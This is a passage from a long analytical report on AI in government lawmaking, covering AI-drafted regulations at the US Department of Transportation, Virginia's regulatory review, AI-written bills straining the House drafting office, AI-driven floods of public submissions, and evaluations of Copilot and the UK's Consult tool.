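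Staff objected that rulemaking requires knowing the subject and existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that mistakes could cause lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. Zerzan had told colleagues that the department did not need perfect or even very good rules, saying "We want good enough," according to notes of the meeting.

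The objection about competence has probably weakened since then. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, and a demonstration from December 2025 is weak evidence of what a model can draft in December 2026. However, that growth rate is based mostly on software tasks, and a court can't run a safety rule to test it the way a programmer can run a program.

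Even a perfect draft would leave most of the delay. Suppose the department meets the 30-day target and later spends another 30 days answering comments and revising. With two White House reviews of 90 days each and a 60-day comment period, the rule would take 300 days, about three times as fast as Public Citizen's estimate of 2.5 years. If Gemini then cut the first 30 days to 20 minutes, the total would fall by only a tenth.

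The department has not removed these delays. *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, a list kept by DOT's Federal Aviation Administration, shows comment periods of 30 to about 60 days for proposals published in August and September 2026. DOT has also made its internal procedures more formal. In 2021 it removed them from the federal code, partly because it thought they could slow important regulatory work. The Federal Register's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) explains that DOT restored them in April 2026 so that staff and regulated companies would know which safeguards to expect.

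### Whether any AI-drafted rule is in force

At least one law written by AI is in force. In November 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre enacted an ordinance about stolen water meters that a councillor had generated with ChatGPT. He did not tell his colleagues until after they had voted for it. The case shows that a model could already write a short, simple law that a council would pass, but it does not show that AI made the council faster.

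The evidence about national regulations is thinner. One DOT employee briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an FAA rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. The department does not seem to have publicly identified the rule since. The FAA's list of proposals includes their titles and dates but not how staff wrote them.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, may provide another example. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* describes DOGE's tool SweetREX, which was created by an undergraduate and runs mainly on Gemini. DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations and reportedly to write all the "deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That would be AI drafting on a substantial scale, but *FAR from the APA* does not establish which of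 the texts became final or how long they took.

A DOGE presentation leaked in July 2025 proposed eliminating half of all federal regulations, with AI drafting the documents and lawyers editing them. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, later observed that the surge of rules due for White House review that autumn had not happened.

As of December 2026, no national government appears to have confirmed both that AI largely drafted a particular final regulation and how long that regulation took from start to finish. Such regulations may exist, since governments can use AI without announcing it. Without a confirmed case and timeline, nobody can compare the forecasts with a completed rule.

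A finished rule must also survive in court. US agencies must show that they reached their decisions by reasoning from the relevant facts. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports former officials' warnings that judges may overturn rules made with AI. Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) describes growing concern that such decisions will be harder to explain and defend.

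The risk of losing in court could cancel the time saved. In a hypothetical case, AI cuts six months from making a rule, but the agency loses 24 months starting again if a court strikes the rule down. Since a quarter of 24 months is six, the agency saves time on average if AI raises the chance of losing in court by less than 25 percentage points. A careful agency could probably stay well below that, but one that publishes unread drafts might not. If it lost, it would also have no valid rule during those 24 months.

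Keeping good records would help an agency defend itself. The U.S. Department of Transportation's AI policy (2026) requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results used for a final document. Under the policy, the department's systems delete prompts and outputs after seven days, but staff must first move any official records to another system. If staff don't save the prompts behind a rule, the department's lawyers may be unable to explain two years later what staff asked the model to do.

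### Whether checking takes longer than writing

The presenter's claim that Gemini can do 80% to 90% of the work leaves out the time people need to check it. Let a be the share of the writing that AI does, and let c be the time people spend instructing the tool, checking its text and fixing it, as a fraction of the time the whole job used to take. If the model itself runs almost instantly, then

drafting speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + c)

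Suppose an AI tool takes over a share a of the time people spend drafting a law or regulation, and checking its output takes a fraction c of the original drafting time. The whole job then takes 1 − a + c of the original time. If nobody checks the output, a tool that does 80% to 90% of the writing makes drafting five to ten times as fast. If checking takes a quarter of the original drafting time, drafting is 2.2 to 2.9 times as fast. If checking takes as long as people used to spend writing the same text (c = a), the tool saves no time.

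People with experience of rulemaking disagree about how large c is. Reeve Bull, who directed Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management during its AI project, writes in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* that AI can do in hours what might take a human reviewer months or years, and that processing its output is far faster than producing the same material from scratch. Skerry, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, expects checking AI output to take experts longer than building the evidence for a rule themselves, because they would have to verify every item the AI relied on and look for anything it missed.

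Both could be right, because they have different tasks in mind. Virginia's tool compared a regulation with the statute meant to authorise it. If the statute allows a fee of $100 and the regulation charges $200, an official who is shown the mismatch can confirm it in minutes. Skerry is thinking of the evidence for an entire rule, where the worst error may be leaving out a study. Ascher makes a similar distinction within legal work. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but confirming that it fits all relevant precedent is much harder. Ascher advises agencies not to use AI where checking its analysis takes about as much effort as doing the analysis themselves.

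Better models will make fewer mistakes, so officials will spend less time fixing them. They won't automatically spend less time checking for them, because an official who must vouch for a text has to read it however good it is. Ascher therefore argues that an agency should limit its use of AI output to what its staff can review. DOT has fewer staff to do this. By January 2026, it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump's return to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Gemini may partly replace their work instead of making the department faster than before.

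### Virginia's search for rules to cut

Virginia has the best data on what happened after a government adopted such a tool. Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered the regulatory review in July 2025. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Governor of Virginia, 2025) describes it as a pilot to reduce regulatory burdens and keep regulations up to date. Vulcan had a three-month contract worth $150,000.

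Virginia made most of its regulatory reductions before it started using AI. The state counted about 340,000 regulatory requirements and had cut or streamlined 26.8% of them by the summer of 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025). An adviser to Vulcan told Reason magazine that officials had gone through the code line by line. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *ORM Achievements* puts the eventual total at 35.7%, or over 119,000 requirements. AI can therefore account for at most about a quarter of the reductions.

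The monthly pace roughly doubled. The first 26.8 percentage points took about three years from the creation of the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management in June 2022, while the next nine took about six months, until Youngkin's term ended in January 2026. In its closing report, the office credits the AI project with accelerating the work.

Other explanations are possible. By then, agencies had three years of practice, the governor was about to leave office, and some changes were probably already under way when the AI review began. One or two large revisions could also have doubled the rate over a short period, since a single revision of the rules on access to state highways accounted for 21,684 of the first 89,000 requirements. A fair test would have given the tool to some agencies before others and compared them.

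The number of requirements cut is also a poor measure of their importance. Cary Coglianese, who directs a research programme on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told VPM News that a quarter or more of the pages might be ones nobody reads or cares about. The state's estimates of annual savings rose from $1.2 billion for the first 89,000 requirements to just over $1.4 billion for 119,000. If the state used the same method for both estimates, the later cuts saved about half as much each, on average, as the earlier ones.

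Virginia's most striking figure for time is for a different stage, regulatory review in the governor's office, which ORM says is "88% faster" than it used to be. This is ambiguous in the same way as the UAE's figure. It could mean that review takes 47% less time, or 88% less, which would be a more than eightfold speedup. Either way, the state shortened the wait for approval, possibly through firmer deadlines or more staff, and the saving would apply equally to rules that people wrote without AI.

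### Work with a reference text and new choices

Drafting is easier to automate when there is a text to compare the result with. To join the EU, for example, Albania must bring its laws into line with a huge body of EU legislation. In December 2023 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Albania would use the technology behind ChatGPT to translate EU law into Albanian and identify what had to change in national law. EU law already sets out what most of these laws should achieve, and an official can compare each proposed clause with the EU original.

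Albania's negotiations have moved quickly. The EU opened the first group of negotiating chapters in October 2024 and the last in November 2025, whereas Montenegro took eight years to open all its chapters. But opening chapters requires the agreement of every member state, and governments became much more willing to enlarge the EU after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so it is hard to credit AI with Albania's faster pace. Albania must also show that its courts and agencies apply the new laws, which takes longer than writing them.

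New Zealand used AI for a more limited task. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in 2025 the office that drafts the country's laws tested a tool that writes first drafts of explanatory notes, clause by clause. The drafter who wrote a clause can quickly check the note against it. The office was concerned about over-reliance on AI and about keeping control of its data, and it does not appear to have published any figure for time saved. Writing a note can also expose a badly worded clause, and drafters might miss such problems if they only skim what the tool produces.

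The UK government has focused its use of AI on the research that comes before drafting. Its Humphrey suite of AI tools, announced in January 2025, includes Lex, which finds and summarises relevant laws for officials, and Parlex, which searches past parliamentary debates. The suite's best-known time saving comes from sorting consultation responses, not from drafting.

Lawmakers writing a new policy, such as a first law on AI companions for children, have no correct version to copy or check their draft against, because the difficult part is deciding what the policy should require. Coglianese told McQue that language models could help lawmakers get from a blank page to a first draft faster but could not supply the judgement that makes a law effective and fair. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, added that models learn from existing laws and may steer lawmakers towards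 past practice even when a new approach would be better.

Coglianese may underrate current models, which can compare policy options and write a case for each. But a legislature has to choose between conflicting goals, and a well-argued recommendation doesn't give the losing side a reason to accept it.

Laws about AI often involve such choices, so drafting tools may help less with the first law on a new problem than with later ones. Once California or the EU has passed a law, legislators elsewhere have a text to adapt, as Priestley did in Vermont. AI could therefore help a good rule spread faster, even if the first government to adopt it takes as long as before.

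### Catching mistakes before they become law

A drafting tool can also save time by catching errors that would otherwise have to be corrected after a law passes. In Estonia, a flaw in gambling tax legislation let online casinos avoid tax in 2026, costing the state about €2 million a month. A member of the public found the flaw with an AI error-checker they had built by describing it to a chatbot. Stokel-Walker reports that Prime Minister Kristen Michal then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

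An error like this loses money and takes time to correct. Officials must draft an amendment and parliament must make room for it on its agenda, which leaves both less time for other laws. One month of the lost tax was more than ten times the price of Virginia's three-month contract, so a checker would pay for itself even if it caught such a mistake only once in several years.

AI is in one respect better suited to finding errors in draft laws than to writing them, because its mistakes are less likely to make the law worse. If the tool points to a particular clause and explains the problem, a lawyer can often judge in a few minutes whether it is real. A missed error leaves parliament no worse off than before, as long as nobody has cut back on human review. But a tool that flags 200 harmless phrases for each real mistake could take up more of a drafting office's time than it saves. The Estonian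 case is a single success, so it can't be used to estimate the ratio of false alarms to real errors. Coglianese has proposed a suitable test, in which trained people and language models look for errors in the same draft laws and researchers compare the results.

Italy's Chamber of Deputies is backing a more routine version of the idea, a project called GENAI4LEX-B that checks bills against official drafting standards. Such checks could reduce the back-and-forth between ministries and legal drafters, but they would not catch a clause that follows every standard and still accidentally exempts casinos.

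### Where drafting holds things up

Drafting is rarely the main cause of delay for a contested rule. Skerry argues that US agencies' largest challenge is corporate and political opposition to finishing rules. Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger regulation, has long experience of that opposition. The slow workplace safety rules described in the previous section support Skerry's argument.

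AI drafting and legal research matter more where staff are scarce. Legislators in Vermont and many other states have no offices or paid staff. Without an AI draft, they may have to use a lobbyist's draft or go without a bill. A small country preparing for EU membership has a similar shortage of lawyers and translators.

Old regulations are neglected too. Bull explains that agencies usually move on to the next problem once they have made a rule, and seldom check whether the rule is still needed. Reviewing an entire code by hand takes so long that few governments try. AI makes regular reviews practical, which could reduce the lag behind technology even if each rulemaking takes as long as before. If an agency finds an outdated rule after one year instead of ten, the public gets the correction nine years sooner.

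## More drafts and comments than officials can review

The third premise is that AI still saves governments time on balance when opponents and petitioners use the same tools. The effort of writing used to limit how much text officials received. Chatbots remove most of that effort, but somebody still has to read what they produce, so the bottleneck moves from writing to checking.

AI often saves time for one person and adds checking for another. Suppose a lobbyist used to spend ten hours writing a bill, and a government lawyer then spent four hours checking it. With AI the lobbyist spends one hour, but the draft contains more mistakes and the lawyer spends six. Their combined time falls from fourteen hours to seven. But if bills were already waiting for the lawyer, she now finishes a third fewer each week, and the lobbyist has nine free hours in which to write more.

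The tools also help people who want to delay or block a decision. A US agency has to answer the substantive arguments in public comments, and opponents can sue if it ignores one, so even a wrong argument takes up the agency's time. *How to Legally Sabotage Administrative Deregulation* (Human Consequences, 2026) advises citizens to flood agencies with accounts of how a rule would harm them, and calls a person who does this a "legal landmine". People can follow this advice without AI, but a chatbot makes it much easier. AI also helps opponents find targets. According to McQue, both lobbyists and state lawmakers use it to transcribe hearings and track hundreds of bills.

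In April 2023, Brookings Institution scholars Bridget Dooling and Mark Febrizio predicted an "arms race" in which commenters and agencies would each respond to the other's use of AI by using more AI, according to the Brennan Center.

### The office that drafts bills for the US House

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel employs nonpartisan lawyers who write the legal text for policies that members and committees choose. They find out what a member wants, work out which existing laws it affects, and write wording to achieve it.

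In August 2026 Politico reported that AI-written drafts were straining the House office that writes legislation, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked with it. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* covers the story in detail. Congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and four staffers involved in drafting said this was becoming routine. The House had encouraged AI use. According to a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation, 150 members' offices had licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant in December 2025, and the rest were to get access the next month.

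One person who has advised the office on technology told Politico anonymously that the lawyers spend longer fixing an AI draft than they would need to write the bill from scratch. Nobody seems to have timed the work, but if the claim is right, a member who sends a finished-looking bill helps the office less than one who sends a paragraph describing the idea. Warren Burke, who heads the office, partly supported the claim in testimony in March 2026, writing that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload". He added that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it. The problem is therefore partly an old one that AI makes more common.

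The typical errors are small but change what a law does. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A $1,000 credit cuts a person's tax by up to $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction saves someone taxed at 22% only $220. A draft might also define "state" as the 50 states, which would exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a programme. AI drafts also cite the wrong sections of existing law.

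Better models will probably make fewer wrong citations, but they can't always determine which kind of tax relief a member wants, and the staffer may not know either. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* notes a concern that staff who draft with AI no longer have to learn an issue as deeply. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* contrasts this with the practice of Ward Hussey, the main drafter of tax laws for much of the postwar period, who questioned staff closely about their choices and the alternatives before writing any legal text. A lawyer who receives a complete AI draft has to ask the same questions after the text is written, and also work out which parts of it anyone intended.

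That practice had faded long before chatbots. In the mid-1990s, the House's tax committee began requiring legal text before its working sessions, and outside groups came to write more of the proposals. TaxProf Blog therefore treats AI as possibly the last stage in a long loss of expertise. It also suggests that AI could help restore some of what Congress lost if staff used it while talking with expert drafters rather than as a substitute for talking with them.

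### The office's workload

The office's workload has grown, according to its own figures, but AI accounts for at most part of the increase. Most of the figures below come from *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, which supported a budget request in April 2025. The Next Web reports the 13-month figures and the latest number of attorneys from Burke's March 2026 testimony. Each Congress lasts two years, and the current one, the 119th, began in January 2025.

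| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced in the House | 6,536 (114th Congress, 2015–16) | 10,564 (118th, 2023–24) | +62% |
| Amendments the office prepared | 14,682 (114th) | 21,484 (118th) | +46% |
| Requests in a Congress's first 60 days | 3,271 (118th) | 5,623 (119th) | +72% |
| Requests in its first 13 months | 21,979 (118th) | 23,239 (119th) | +5.7% |
| Attorneys | 47 (2018) | 78 (2025) | +66% |
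| Attorneys' average experience | 15.5 years (2018) | 12.1 years (April 2025) | −22% |

The 72% rise that Politico cited covers only the first 60 days of each Congress. Subtracting those days from the 13-month totals shows that requests fell about 6% over the remaining months, from 18,708 in the previous Congress to 17,616 in the current one. Much of the early surge was apparently work that arrived sooner than usual, so nobody can attribute the 72% rise to AI alone.

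The longer trend also began too early for AI to be the main cause. Nearly four-fifths of the growth in bills between the 114th and 118th Congresses had happened by the end of the 117th, only weeks after ChatGPT came out. The Supreme Court has since added to Congress's work. Its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and BPC Action (2026), an advocacy group, points out that Congress must now write more explicit laws.

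The number of attorneys rose by 15% between 2024 and 2025, faster than the number of requests. If the office is overloaded, the more likely reason is that each request takes longer, either because the drafts are worse or because the attorneys are newer. The share of attorneys with less than ten years of service rose from 40% in 2018 to 56% by April 2025. Burke describes a "training bottleneck", in which the experts who draft in a field also have to train its new attorneys, so hiring slows a team down at first.

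In the 118th Congress, the office drafted 30,494 bills, nearly three for each of the 10,564 that members introduced. Anything that makes it easier to request a bill could increase the number drafted without changing the number introduced.

Politico found no bill put to a vote in either chamber that was entirely AI-written. So far, the reported harm is that the office loses time. Charlotte Lee, who helped design software for the office, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while the office cannot use commercial AI tools. However, Burke testified in March that a group of the office's staff is evaluating Copilot with the House's permission. Wilson (2026), of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, told a House committee that approving a new tool can take over a year, and proposed giving the office $50,000 to experiment.

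### Why a small overload causes a long wait

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why an office can seem to cope well and then suddenly fall behind. In its simplest model, requests arrive at random, one server handles them in order, and the time each takes also varies at random. The average time a request spends waiting and being handled is then

mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

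Capacity is the number of requests the office could handle in a week if it were always busy, and arrivals are the number that come in. The formula works only while capacity exceeds arrivals. Otherwise, the backlog keeps growing and there is no stable average.

In a hypothetical example, an office can check 100 drafts a week and receives 50. The average time from a draft's arrival to the end of its check is 1/50 of a week, or 0.8 hours of a 40-hour week. If arrivals rise by 72%, to 86 a week, the average rises to 1/14 of a week, or about 2.9 hours, which is about 3.6 times as long.

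| Change | Arrivals per week | Capacity per week | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 0.8 hours |
| 72% more drafts | 86 | 100 | 2.9 hours |
| 90% more drafts | 95 | 100 | 8 hours |
| Same number, but each takes 72% longer to check | 50 | 58 | 4.9 hours |
| 72% more drafts and 36% more capacity | 86 | 136 | 0.8 hours |

Increasing the time needed to check each draft does more harm here than increasing the number of drafts by the same percentage, because it reduces capacity. This matters for the House office, where the number of requests has barely grown but the lawyers may need longer for each. The last row is more encouraging. The office can absorb 72% more drafts by raising its capacity by 36%, because only the gap between capacity and arrivals matters.

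A real office has many lawyers, puts urgent work first and gets busy at predictable times, so the formula can't predict its delays, but it does suggest which remedies would help. Burke hopes to create a "floater team" of two or three attorneys who would move each week to whichever subject had the worst backlog. In the formula, merging two equally busy teams doubles capacity and arrivals, and therefore the difference between them, which halves the mean time.

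### Comments, complaints and lawsuits

Outside legislatures, the broadest evidence is in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026). It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act with some independence. The paper lists 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions, including claims in German social courts and lawsuits that Americans filed without a lawyer. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* adds freedom of information requests, planning objections and compensation claims. In each case, a public body or a credible observer blamed AI for the surge. This shows a widespread impression among people who deal with the requests, but not how many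 requests AI wrote.

British public bodies report receiving more and longer messages. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes* summarises a Guardian report of November 2026, in which a caseworker for a Labour member of parliament estimated that AI writes about half of the emails her office receives. Local government lawyers said that complaints that were once two pages are often ten times longer, and that some reach 200 pages. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in a year, about 19 per working day. The caseworker's estimate is a guess, because a council can't reliably count AI-written emails, but the length of a complaint is easy to measure.

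US agencies have received large numbers of comments without any clear sign that AI was responsible. Marcum and Paine (2026) write in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that a proposed rule rarely attracts more than 100,000. Two recent proposals did, one to revise the rules for federal grants and one on whom the census should count. Both were drastic changes in areas that normally draw little attention, which is enough to explain a strong response.

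Reported comment counts can also be badly wrong. Reporters put the number of comments on the grant rules at 500,000, but Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found about 164,000. Regulations.gov had let anyone who attached a file enter how many people the comment represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the total. In a test, Marcum and Haddad raised the count for one proposal from 310 to over a million in a day. The agency that runs the site removed that option in September 2026.

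The number of comments also matters less in US law than their content. Marcum and Paine, who both answered comments as federal officials, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider volume. A thousand copies of one letter raise the same issues as a single copy, and software could group identical letters long before chatbots existed. But AI can word each comment differently, which makes copies harder to spot, or give each its own argument, which leaves officials with more points to answer.

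Elected boards may respond to the number of comments even where courts do not. The Los Angeles Times reported that an AI-powered campaign platform generated more than 20,000 comments against a Southern California proposal to phase out gas appliances. The regional air quality board rejected the proposal in June 2025. This is the closest thing to a documented case of AI-written comments changing a decision, but industry groups also opposed the plan, and the board might have voted the same way without the comments. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several US communities receiving large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy. These may have been produced without AI, since people were faking comments before chatbots existed.

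### Using AI to sort submissions

Officials can use AI to read submissions, just as petitioners can use it to write them. Noveck argues in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* that, with AI, listening to the public no longer gets harder as more people take part. Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, once helped a US presidential transition team collect 44,000 ideas from the public, but the team had no way to find the good ones.

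Reading comments by hand takes a lot of staff time. Noveck cites a UK government estimate that a consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months, or about 400 responses per analyst per month. At that rate, one analyst would need about 34 years to read the 164,000 comments on US grant rules.

An AI tool can remove duplicates, group comments that make the same point, and pass each group to the right expert. It can also pick out comments that offer evidence or disagree with the rest. Bowling Green, Kentucky, used a free tool in this way to sort more than 8,000 comments on its future growth.

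Brazil's Senate has a larger and more regular programme. It invites the public to send questions for witnesses, and staff pass the most useful ones to the chair of each hearing. The Senate received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023 and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024, so the average per hearing rose from about 84 to 157. Senators still responded to roughly 90% of them, according to Noveck. The Senate has begun to use AI to summarise and group the questions, though Noveck does not say how much AI contributed to the high response rate. The Senate's task is also easier than a US agency's, because a chair may ignore any question without risking a lawsuit.

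A summary that groups comments on a proposed rule by theme could omit the most important one. For example, 9,999 comments might complain about the cost of a pipeline rule while one points out that a required valve fails in cold weather. SEJ reported that former officials have warned about courts overturning AI-assisted rules, and those warnings would apply here too. According to FedScoop, the Congressional Research Service tried six models on about 1,000 bills and found that most of the output did not meet its standards, though newer models may do better.

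Specialised tools can avoid some errors by flagging uncertain cases instead of guessing. The House's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change existing law, and it returns an error when it can't confidently place a change. First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By* reports that Lee, who worked on the suite, recalled it asking people to verify the changes it could not compute. A lawyer can then concentrate on the doubtful passages.

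A surge in requests can also mean that more people are getting what they were already entitled to. A Computer Weekly columnist estimated that an AI agent could appeal against a British household's council tax band for about 12p and one click. Some of the people who had never appealed were presumably paying too much. The effort of writing a good letter used to discourage people with little time or education, even when they had a strong case. *When AI floods government services*, from the Dutch research institute TNO, predicts both easier access to services and heavier pressure on them.

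### Whether checking can keep up with writing

Officials' workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the time they spend on each one. If AI cuts that time by 80%, an agency can handle five times as many submissions with the same staff. If submissions increase sixfold, officials will have more work than they did before the agency had the tool.

Better AI helps both the people who file comments and the officials who review them, but the officials may reach their limit sooner. A petitioner can let an agent write and file an objection without reading it, while the law or ordinary caution may require an official to read every objection. Institutions that are allowed to ignore repetitive or weak submissions, as Brazil's senators are, have a much better chance of keeping up.

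Faster sorting is of little use if nothing happens afterwards. In the first seven years of Madrid's online platform for public proposals, residents submitted over 28,000 proposals and the city enacted one. Each proposal needed the support of 1% of the population and then waited more than a year for a final decision. Software that read the proposals faster would not have removed the support threshold or the wait.

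Institutions can ask for submissions that are easier to check. Noveck helped create Peer-to-Patent, which asked the public whether the invention in a patent application already existed. Examiners got specific evidence and little spam. A legislature could likewise ask which clause of a bill is unclear and what wording would fix it. AI can write plausible answers to such questions too, but an official can check a proposed correction to one clause faster than a ten-page letter.

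The House office now has a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and don't want a legal review. This saves the lawyers time, but some of those drafts may contain errors that a review would have caught. A safer way to save time would be to have staff run their drafts through the Comparative Print Suite before sending them in. The Clerk of the House reports that all House staff have access to at least the suite's basic edition. This check could catch many faulty citations, but not a draft that creates a tax credit when the member wanted a grant.

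Limits on the public's submissions are harder to design fairly. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan point out that capping the number of requests per person is unlikely to help when the problem is that each request has become more complex. A page limit would deal with the 200-page complaint, but it could also cut out evidence that a complicated case needs. A fee would deter careless requests, but it would also deter sound requests from people who can't afford it.

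## AI in policy analysis, consultation and decisions

To prepare a law, officials write and check legal text, but they also read evidence, ask the public for its views, estimate what each option would do and look for a version that enough people will accept. AI tools can help with all of this as decision support, meaning they inform or advise an official who still makes the decision.

The second premise holds for this work only if the tools save time overall. A tool might save working time, change the quality of the analysis or lead to an earlier decision, and any of these can happen without the others. Evaluators have often measured working time and sometimes quality, but none of the evaluations below measured how much sooner a government made a decision.

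### Summarising evidence and bills

Governments have run large tests of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. Like the drafting tools described earlier, Copilot retrieves relevant text before it answers a question, but it searches the files and emails the user is allowed to open.

Three British evaluations cover trials that began in autumn 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 12 public bodies. The other two each cover one ministry that also took part in that trial. DWP (2026) covers the Department for Work and Pensions, and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers that department.

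| Evaluation | Evidence | Time saved | Comparison with non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 survey replies from a trial with 20,000 staff | 26 minutes a day | None |
| DWP | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day | Yes, but without random assignment |
| Department for Business and Trade | 300 diaries, 19 interviews and some observed tasks | 1.3 hours per document drafted, 0.8 hours per research summary | A few interviews and observed tasks |

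The time savings are all self-reported. DWP's estimate is probably the more reliable of the two daily figures, because it adjusts for differences between users and non-users in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. But many users had volunteered, and nobody had measured their work before the trial.

Even the higher figure, 26 minutes, is only about 6% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. A 24-month process would finish about six weeks sooner if it consisted entirely of civil servants' work and they put all the time they saved back into it.

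The Department for Business and Trade reached less favourable conclusions, partly because, unlike the cross-government survey, it subtracted the time people spent on Copilot outputs they never used and on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. These adjustments cut the average saving on a research summary from 1.6 hours to 0.8, and on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed users becoming more productive. The evaluators found no robust evidence of higher productivity, although they had collected little data on it. Some users spent the saved time on more strategic work, while others used it for training or a lunchtime walk.

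The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes on average, compared with 42 for non-users, and scored 4 out of 5 for accuracy instead of 2.5. On data analysis in Excel, they were slower (25 minutes compared with about 21) and less accurate (1.5 compared with 2.7). With so few people, differences in individual skill could explain either result. The Excel result is also a poor guide to current models, which are much better at technical work than 2024 models.

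Policy staff seem to have benefited less than others. The Government Digital Service found that policy teams struggled with nuance and with sources that contained conflicting opinions. Interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade thought Copilot suited human resources and communications better than law and policy, where a single wrong word can matter. In a similar Australian government trial, 69% of surveyed users agreed that Copilot made them faster and 61% that it improved their work, but these benefits were also self-reported.

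The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which provides nonpartisan research to the US Congress, applied a stricter test to AI-written bill summaries. In 2024 its interim director told a House panel that he was excited about developing models to help with a "huge backlog" of summaries, according to FedScoop. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that at a hearing in June 2026, Director Karen Donfried said less than 3% of the summaries from the six models CRS tried had met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Legis1, a political news service, puts the total at 3,000 summaries, which means fewer than 90 passed.

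The 3% figure does not show how much work the failed summaries would have saved. An analyst could fix one misleading word in a minute, but might have to rewrite a summary that got a bill's main purpose wrong. The tests also took place over two years, so some of the models were probably much weaker than today's. CRS plans a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Copilot in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

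Better bill summaries would probably not make many votes happen sooner. Donfried said that CRS mostly needs help with bills that never reach the floor, because its analysts already give priority to those that do. Clearing the backlog would still help people follow what Congress is considering.

CRS is now looking for smaller jobs that AI can do reliably. In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried describes dividing the work on a summary into steps. For example, AI might identify the bills heading for a vote so that analysts know which to summarise first.

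Some congressional offices are less cautious. Representative Keith Self's staff built a tool that summarises bills, recommends floor strategies and drafts a regulatory impact statement for less than a dollar per analysis. The Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* presents the tool as early proof that AI can help members, but gives no accuracy figures. A rough summary may be enough for an office deciding which bills to read, but CRS has to write summaries that members of both parties can rely on without reading the bill.

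### Sorting consultation responses

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Analysts usually read a sample, agree on a list of common themes, and then record which themes each response raises. The government's AI tool Consult instead proposes themes based on all the responses, and policy staff merge, reword or add to them. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes, and staff check the assignments.

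*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe et al., 2025) describes the first test of the AI tool Consult on a live consultation, which the Scottish Government held on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures and which drew about 2,000 responses. Six officials divided the answers between them and corrected any of Consult's choices they disagreed with.

The evaluation uses an F1 score, a measure of how closely two sets of labels match:

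F1 = 2m / (2m + e + o)

Here m is the number of themes that Consult and the official both assigned, e is the number of extra themes that only Consult assigned, and o is the number of the official's themes that Consult omitted. If Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer and the official assigns A, B and C, then m is 2, e is 0, o is 1 and F1 is 4/5, or 0.8. A perfect match scores 1.

Consult's average score was 0.76, and the Scottish officials left its choices unchanged for 60% of the answers. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time. But the officials saw Consult's choices before making their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

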